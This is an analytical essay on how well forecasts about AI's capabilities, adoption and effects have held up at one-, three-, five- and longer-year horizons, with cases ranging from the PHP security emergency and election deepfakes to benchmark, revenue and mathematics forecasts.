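When defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. When defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping attackers. Long-range forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether the slow fixes of 2026 persist. A forecast that AI will make software less secure could be right for 2027 and wrong for 2035 if maintainers catch up, but could be right for both years if they don't. The example leaves out that the two sides may use similar models and so find the same flaws, which would help defenders who fix them promptly.

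Releasing a fix creates a risk because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Defenders may have six months to prepare for a new capability but much less time to deal with a particular flaw.

### The PHP emergency

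On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would outpace the fixes. The warnings got a quick response. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

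Later reports described more damage, though still far from a global disaster. Attackers made their first attempts on October 17, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By October 29, one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks, and another described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that breached servers affiliated with the US government (Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and went after targets in four countries. More than 22.6 million internet-exposed systems were potentially vulnerable, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, found that attackers had not compromised any sites running WordPress,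 the popular publishing software written in PHP.

In late November, a related flaw reopened the same route for attackers (Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the underlying bug long before the emergency, so a lack of time was not the only problem. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the emergency had been real or an overreaction.

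### When a predicted disaster does not happen

Defenders may have prevented the mass attacks on PHP, or the threat may have been smaller than people feared. More harm may also have come later or gone unmeasured. The lack of a disaster can't show which explanation is right, because a warning can prevent the harm it predicts by leading people to protect themselves.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that a threat is serious. A serious threat has an 80 percent chance of causing mass harm if nobody acts and a 10 percent chance if defenders do. A minor threat has a 5 percent chance either way. If nobody acts and no mass harm follows, the probability that the threat was serious is

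0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 17 percent

If defenders act and no mass harm follows, it is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49 percent

A month without attacks would reveal a lot about whether a warning was right if people had ignored it, but very little if they had acted on it, because their response may have prevented the attacks. But if every absence of disaster is credited to the warning, the warning can never be proven wrong, so other evidence is needed.

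| Explanation | Attempted attacks | Places without the defense | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders prevented the harm | Many, mostly blocked | Much more harm | Harm grows if the defense lapses |
| The threat was overstated | Few, or many that achieve little | Little harm there either | Harm stays low |
| The harm was late or unmeasured | Possibly rising | No clear difference yet | Harm appears as time passes or data improve |

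The PHP decoy servers provide some of this evidence. Attackers got into them, so the flaws were real. However, the security practitioner Sanabria wrote in the second week that the flaws were very hard to exploit and that none of the publicly available attack code seemed to work. Sanabria also hoped that the hype had helped security staff get the support they needed to install fixes. According to Arghire, many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. If most of those servers escaped attack without any other protection, the emergency fixes cannot be the main reason for the lack of mass attacks. The best test would compare attacks on servers that had the fixes by a given date with attacks on similar servers that did not. Until someone does this, the difficulty of the attack and the quick response are both plausible partial explanations for the lack of mass attacks, though the government-linked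 breach shows that there was some harm.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The 2024 elections followed a similar course. In January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned about their use in elections. The same month, an automated phone call imitating President Biden's voice discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. Many people expected *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings and images made with AI, to disrupt elections around the world.

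Later assessments found much less disruption than expected. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. In November 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no good evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. They said this was mainly because there was too little data on how such content affects voters, and they thought the disinformation had inflamed political debate.

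Defenders did act. American regulators declared AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls illegal within weeks of the New Hampshire call. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the US election. But many of those requests may have been jokes, and anyone ChatGPT refused could try another tool. Bernardi and colleagues noted in May 2024 that tools for making synthetic media, including some with open weights, were already widely available. Refusals by a few companies therefore probably do not explain most of the difference between the forecasts and what happened.

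There is better evidence that the threat was overstated. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. It argued that people could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for instance by editing a video or giving it a false caption. If fakes were already cheap and the hard part was getting people to believe them, making them cheaper would change little.

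Some harm may still have gone unmeasured. Bernardi and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", in which public figures dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Counting deepfakes would not capture this or any gradual loss of trust. Researchers could learn more by comparing elections that had strong protections with those that had weak ones, and by testing how much fakes change people's minds. The evidence from 2024 mostly suggests that forecasters exaggerated the short-term danger. It is a much weaker guide to 2028, when fakes will be more convincing and campaigns will have had four more years to learn how to use them.

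### The warnings about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and warned that the effects "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from a few weeks earlier that these fears seemed wrong. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities, for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert had concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. After the PHP emergency and other serious disclosures in October, Lambert still largely stood by this but was "nervous about it".

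Lambert's evidence is relevant to Wiblin's warning but does not test it, because Wiblin was talking about attackers getting Mythos in April, before most defenders had prepared. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent months using closed models to find and fix flaws, so a quiet first month shows at most that releasing the model after defenders had time to adapt did little immediate harm. Researchers could give GLM-5.3 the versions of important software in use in April and count the serious flaws it finds that defenders had fixed by its release. A high count would mean the delay probably prevented some harm, while a low count would make Lambert's view more plausible.

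## At which horizons have forecasts about AI been right?

The published records only partly support the idea that forecasts about AI fail mainly because people adapt their behavior. If that were the main reason, forecasts should do well at one year and worse at each longer horizon, as people have more time to react. Forecasts of AI's capabilities have followed this pattern. They have been fairly good at one year and much too cautious at three years or more, but a model's score on a math test hardly depends on how employers or students react to AI. Forecasts of adoption and effects do depend on such reactions, and some were badly wrong within a year.

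The table below sorts forecasts by horizon and by kind of claim. The one-year figures come from an AI Digest survey about 2025, which Epoch AI helped analyze. The three-year figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the tournament's results. The five-year figures come from LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows show a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne and a survey of AI researchers from December 2024.

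| Horizon | Kind of claim | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Capability | 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 40.7% |
| 1 year | Capability | 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 82% |
| 1 year | Adoption | $16 billion in annualized revenue for three AI companies | $30.4 billion |
| 1 year | Effect | 2% of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.6% |
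| 3 years | Capability | 2.3% chance (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) of AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold level in July 2025 |
| 5 years | Capability | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 5 years | Capability | 20% chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Solved in September 2026 |
| 10 to 20 years | Capability | 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation | Too vague to score |
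| 30 years | Capability | AI solves a famous open math problem by about 2054 | Solved in September 2026 |

The only claim in the table about AI's effects has a horizon of one year. Forecasters have made many claims with longer horizons, about unemployment, growth and catastrophe, but the dates they forecast for have not arrived.

### One year ahead

The AI Digest found its 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They expected AI to advance quickly, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. This expectation helped them forecast benchmark results well. Besides FrontierMath, their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. It was about 13 points too low on a test of using a computer and 20 points too low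 on Cybench.

Some forecasters who guessed too low on Cybench expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They had made an adapted-behavior forecast, but the companies did not react as they expected. Others failed to extend the trend in earlier scores.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. But three questions about one company are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and without the weapons question the score would improve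 to 0.14.

Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Someone who forecast $16 billion expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure can therefore account for roughly 40 percent of the miss. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8 over the following year, and the rest of the miss was a failure to foresee how fast companies and individuals would start paying for AI.

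The public's reaction was much weaker than forecasters expected. The share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6 percent, while the median forecaster expected 2 percent. Some who forecast more than 5 percent thought job losses and safety worries would alarm people. Short-term forecasts of other effects can also be wrong. The experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial with developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

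Since 2018, each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended with up to ten predictions for the following year. The report grades its own predictions in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Each prediction names an event and a deadline but gives no probability, so nobody can check the report's calibration. A 48 percent hit rate would be poor for events that usually happen but impressive for rare ones, and the report says that most of its predictions are about rare events, such as a particular merger collapsing.

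Predictions about products and company behavior did best in the editions up to 2024, scoring 75 percent if a partial hit counts as half. Predictions about geopolitics and investment each scored 38 percent, though there were only four of each. Many of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but it was roughly right by 2022, four years after they made it, when chips were at the center of American export controls.

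### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

Forecasts for the end of 2026 are still a few weeks from their deadline, but AI passed several of them long ago. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how METR's time horizon would change, using the stricter version that requires the best model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

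The experts' answers also imply that they expected a slowdown. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 at the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert did not expect this before 2030. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

A forecast of coding ability was overtaken even sooner. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the problems on a very hard programming test by the end of 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. But the test was small. A reader pointed out that 33 percent meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier leading models had each solved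 one, so a single problem could put a forecast off by about 7 percentage points.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked published forecasts and Todd's own answers as a member of the panel. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40 percent by then, and they made their forecast months before Todd and the panel made theirs. The difference suggests that a forecast's accuracy can depend as much on who makes it as on its horizon.

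Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. Todd also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points. On the hardest tests, a rise from 2 to 4 percent has tended to precede a similar doubling from 10 to 20 percent, so the early gains look deceptively small.

Adoption forecasts for 2026 were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

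By contrast, the forecast that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now has held up. Most forecasters made it, including Todd, who wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. It is the least dramatic forecast in the record and one of the few about effects that have been right. It was also a fixed-behavior forecast in practice, since it relied on most employers and workers taking years to change.

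### Three years ahead

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Those 38 covered AI benchmarks, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The participants greatly underestimated AI progress. The tournament covered the Mathematical Olympiad and three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (an exam across many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). On the benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred probabilities of 7 to 20 percent, and experts gave them 21 to 44 percent. Across all four outcomes, the average was 9.7 percent for superforecasters and 24.6 percent for experts. If treated as ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, the forecasts have Brier scores of 0.82 and 0.58, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The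 four outcomes are hardly independent, because one unexpectedly fast advance in language models raised all the scores together.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. So the underestimates of AI did not come from a general habit of expecting little change. The forecasts may have differed in this way because a better model can raise a benchmark score on the day it is finished, whereas cheap hydrogen requires factories, suppliers and customers. But forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers too.

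Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual participants still did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule that continued the trend.

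The organizers hoped to use short-range accuracy to tell whose views on the distant future to trust, but participants' scores on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with the chance they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the rest. A good record on questions about 2025 is still a reason to listen to someone about 2027, but it does not settle disagreements about human extinction.

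Evidence from outside AI covers longer periods. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance of being right. They argued that events are generally harder to predict further ahead, but that predictability declines at different rates for different subjects. AI capabilities have changed much faster than borders, so 25-year forecasts about them are likely to be less accurate.

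### The 47 percent estimate

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne, became the best-known long-range forecast about automation, although they were careful not to make the forecast that people remember. They asked machine learning researchers to help judge whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and on descriptions of the work, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers.

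The paper says that these jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". It does not estimate how many would be, because that depends on wages, regulation and public resistance as well as on technology. Its forecast is therefore a capability claim with a very loose date. News reports often turned it into the effect claim that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. American employment grew over the following decade, which refutes the news reports but not the paper.

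In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in American employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. The probabilities added nothing to predictions based on existing measures of how much routine work each occupation involves. Coelli and Borland also criticized the original 70 judgments, on which every other probability depends, as subjective.

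The test covers only half of the shorter period that Frey and Osborne mentioned, so it cannot show what will happen by 2033. It does show that the ranking was little help in the first five years, when governments and schools were already citing it. As with Hinton's advice about radiologists, a claim about what machines could do was a poor guide to jobs.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below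 30 percent.

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem about a year later. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the proof the same day. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved a second, more famous one, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

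If the question counts these proofs, LEAP's forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, its forecast of 20 percent by 2030 gets 0.64, and its forecast of 60 percent by 2040 gets 0.16. The forecast with the shortest horizon scores worst because an early event resolves all three as true, and that forecast gave it the lowest probability.

The panel's shorter forecasts are close to what a simple historical rate would give. One problem solved in 25 years amounts to a 4 percent chance per year. The chance of at least one solution within n years is then

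1 − 0.96ⁿ

Counting from September 2025, the historical rate gives probabilities of about 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by the end of 2030 and 46 percent by the end of 2040. Several panelists with low forecasts cited the historical record. It was a sensible starting point, but it measured how fast people had solved the problems without AI. That rate stopped applying once AI could also do this kind of mathematics, much as an economic relationship can fail when policy changes.

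Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. They were nearly right about the problem and the date, but OpenAI published the first solution.

The panel was cautious partly because of the prize's rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it makes an award, and some panelists thought this made a positive answer by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. Their forecasts therefore depended partly on how long mathematicians take to check and accept a proof. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it too can stay open for years after the problem is solved.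 In a copy from June 2026, its median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

The error in the December 2024 survey is harder to excuse. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. AI solved one less than two years after the survey.

Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far off even a few days before the announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 just before it was announced, and had expected one in the 2040s as recently as July. Many had probably not updated their forecasts for some time, so their actual views may have been somewhat more accurate. Still, hardly anyone outside the project expected a proof that month. When a small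 team makes a breakthrough, outsiders have little to extrapolate from until the team announces it.

### Forecasters who expected too much, and those who changed their minds

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. It describes AI taking over the work of improving AI during 2027, but it also gives numbers for many earlier dates, so its authors could start grading it before then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July.

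If a forecast gets the pace of events wrong by a constant factor, its error in months grows with the horizon. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed six months after publication comes about three months late. An event that it placed at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, comes about 18 months late, in mid-2029. At 75 percent, the later event comes 11 months late.

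The individual predictions behind these averages varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario had its largest company earning $38 billion. The February estimate also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories, but the plain mean of the individual predictions was 75 percent and their median was 84 percent. The scenario describes the single course of events its authors thought most likely, so their median dates were later.

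*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that predicted human-level AI by 2027, has had similarly mixed results after two years. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that freely available models would fade away), two as open and two as too early to grade. Todd thinks that leaders of AI companies have been only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that it would have worked well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take 6 to 18 months.

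Experts' ratings of AI's likely impact have risen slightly on average. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP asked the same people twice to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier rating, while 15 percent went up by more than that and 11 percent went down by more. In the spring survey, which took place before the two proofs, the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable price, only by 2050.

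The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. He once wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as skeptics predicted. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for slower timelines, gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

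Someone could believe both forecasts despite the years between them, because Patel's is about what AI will be able to do, and full automation also requires people to put it to use. The two men do disagree about whether AI's success in mathematics will carry over to work in which nobody can quickly check an answer, and neither man's record so far can settle that.

Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. Before the Riemann proof, bettors gave a 5 percent chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028. After the proof, they raised their estimate to more than 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but the jump was an overreaction.

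### Does adaptation explain the pattern?

Adaptation explains little about the accuracy of capability forecasts, which make up most of the forecasts that have been scored. Developers do adapt to benchmarks by training their models to do well on them, as in the simulation by Dave and colleagues. But forecasters knew this, and some of those who overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score gave it as a reason for expecting a high one. The larger errors came from underestimating how fast the technology itself would improve.

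Forecasts of adoption and effects depend more on people's behavior, which forecasters misjudged in both directions. Customers paid for AI sooner than expected, while the public grew alarmed more slowly. Assuming that people always react slowly would have improved forecasts of public concern but made forecasts of revenue even worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. His example is self-driving taxis, which need approval city by city. The comparison suits taxis and hospitals better than chatbots and coding assistants, which need no such approval.

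Poor data explain some of the errors that look like failures to foresee behavior. The outdated revenue figure is one case, and LEAP's question about how much work people do with AI's help is another. The panelists saw a starting figure of 2 percent, from an early version of a study, and most expected about 4 percent by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7 percent. A later version of the study implied that the share was already about 4.1 percent in November 2024, so it had probably reached the panel's forecast for 2025 before the panel made it. Epoch AI suspects that thin data partly explain why the AI Digest's respondents did worse on real-world questions than on benchmarks.

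The choice of questions also affects the record. A tournament full of unlikely events rewards people who predict no change, and a list of bold predictions does the opposite, so their hit rates are not comparable. Wording can matter even more. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to a LEAP question that offered three scenarios for 2030. Even the "slow" scenario had AI doing about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so respondents who expected little progress had no scenario that described their view. Murphy replied that they could pick the closest match and that the panel's other questions covered a wider range.

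Bouchard's other objection had more effect, leading the institute to change the wording of its report. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A person who expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid progress" would give the same answer whether they were certain of that figure or merely thought it likely. Bouchard also cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples of other rare events. Because the way a question is asked can change answers that much, a difference between the answers to two differently worded questions may not reflect a change in forecasters' beliefs.

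Finally, the long-range forecasts that already have an outcome are an unrepresentative sample. If a forecast says something will happen in 2035, an earlier arrival shows that it was too cautious, but no one can tell that it was too bold until 2035 has passed. Suppose forecasters in 2025 expected 20 milestones to arrive in 2035, and ten arrive in 2028 and ten in 2042. The forecasts are right on average, but anyone who scores them in 2030 will find ten that were too cautious and none that were too bold, because the other ten are still open. The forecasts about Millennium Prize Problems and FrontierMath in 2030 come from such a sample.

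This cannot be the whole explanation for the underestimates. The tournament's and AI Digest's questions about AI had fixed dates, so they would have shown overestimates as well as underestimates. But the explanation does mean that the table's five-year rows are weak evidence about five-year forecasts in general and no evidence about forecasts of effects. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030 and include labor force participation in rich countries, which depends on what employers and workers do as well as on what AI can do.

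## How can a forecast state its horizon and its assumptions about behavior?

Nobody can score the claim that AI coding assistants will cut the need for programmers by 30 percent. To turn it into a forecast, its author would have to give a probability and state eight things:

- *The system and its expected upgrades.* A forecast about today's coding assistants differs from one about whatever is on sale in 2036.
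- *The population.* "Programmers" could mean one company's staff or everyone in the United States who writes software for a living.
- *The outcome measure*, such as jobs, hours or pay, and the source of the figures.
- *The comparison*, such as today's level or an estimate of the level without AI.
- *The dates* on which the author makes the forecast and to which it applies.
- *Who adapts, and how far.* "Customers will buy 40 percent more software by 2029" is an assumption that someone can check, while "the market will adjust" is not.
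- *Policy*, meaning the laws and public programs that the author expects.
- *Grounds for revision*, meaning evidence, named in advance, that would change the forecast.

### The programmer claim at three horizons

Suppose a forecaster rewrites the claim in December 2026. "Programmers" now means people employed as software developers in the United States, according to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. The forecaster compares the average for each future year with the average for 2026. The AI systems are the coding assistants and agents on sale at the time. The forecaster expects them to keep improving quickly and expects no law restricting their use in writing software. The numbers in the table are invented.

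| Year | Reactions assumed | Median change in jobs | 80 percent range | Chance of a fall of 30 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Employers hire fewer beginners but keep most other staff, and customers order little extra | −2% | −10% to +5% | 2% |
| 2029 | Firms reorganize their teams around agents, software gets somewhat cheaper, and fewer students choose computing | −7% | −30% to +12% | 10% |
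| 2036 | Customers order far more software, and schools and employers have redefined the job | +5% | −50% to +50% | 25% |

The forecaster thinks a large fall is unlikely by 2027 and quite possible by 2036, although the median forecast for 2036 is a small rise. The range widens with the horizon because the forecaster is less sure how people will react. The forecaster promises to revise the later rows if software prices have fallen by the end of 2027 but orders have not risen, or if firms start to release AI-written software without human review. The old version has to stay on the record and be scored too, because otherwise a forecaster could hide misses by revising.

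The original claim was that AI would cut the need for programmers, but the table covers any fall in their number, including one caused by a recession. A forecast of AI's own effect would also need a method for estimating employment without AI, such as comparing exposed occupations with others. Researchers can disagree about that comparison for years, as the studies of young workers show.

### A survey with three scenarios

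Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) met most of these requirements in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. For most outcomes, they asked about both 2030 and 2050 and specified the official data series that would settle the question.

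Participants gave one forecast that reflected everything they believed, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of day-long freelance software jobs, as in the LEAP question that Bouchard criticized. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it, and robots can do housework faster than most people. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as reliable as a professional and no more expensive. The table shows the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecasts.

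| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025 to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, start of 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, start of 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

The survey also covered six policies, including support for retraining, a universal basic income and a federal job guarantee. Participants forecast growth and labor force participation (the share of adults who have or are looking for a job) without any of the policies and with each one alone. The median economist expected retraining support to raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by one point if AI progress was rapid. The median economist also expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by two points, whether or not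 AI progress was rapid.

To find out why the forecasts varied, Karger and colleagues used each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts to reconstruct the full range of outcomes that person thought possible. They then pooled these ranges and divided the variance into parts. For growth to 2030, 78.7 percent of the variance came from each economist's uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario. Another 16.1 percent came from disagreement among economists about the same scenario, and only 5.1 percent came from differences between scenarios. So even knowing in advance that progress would not be rapid would have reduced the standard deviation of the pooled forecast only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points.

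Cunningham compared 14 growth forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree about the AI and not about the economics, but these economists disagreed about the economics instead. That result may depend partly on how Karger and colleagues set up the question. They acknowledge that two people who assume "rapid progress" may picture different abilities, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about economics is really about AI. Also, the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth question covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, so the abilities in the rapid scenario might arrive too late to affect growth in that period. This timing gap cannot be the whole explanation, because scenarios account for only about 5 percent of the variance in growth forecasts for the late 2040s too.

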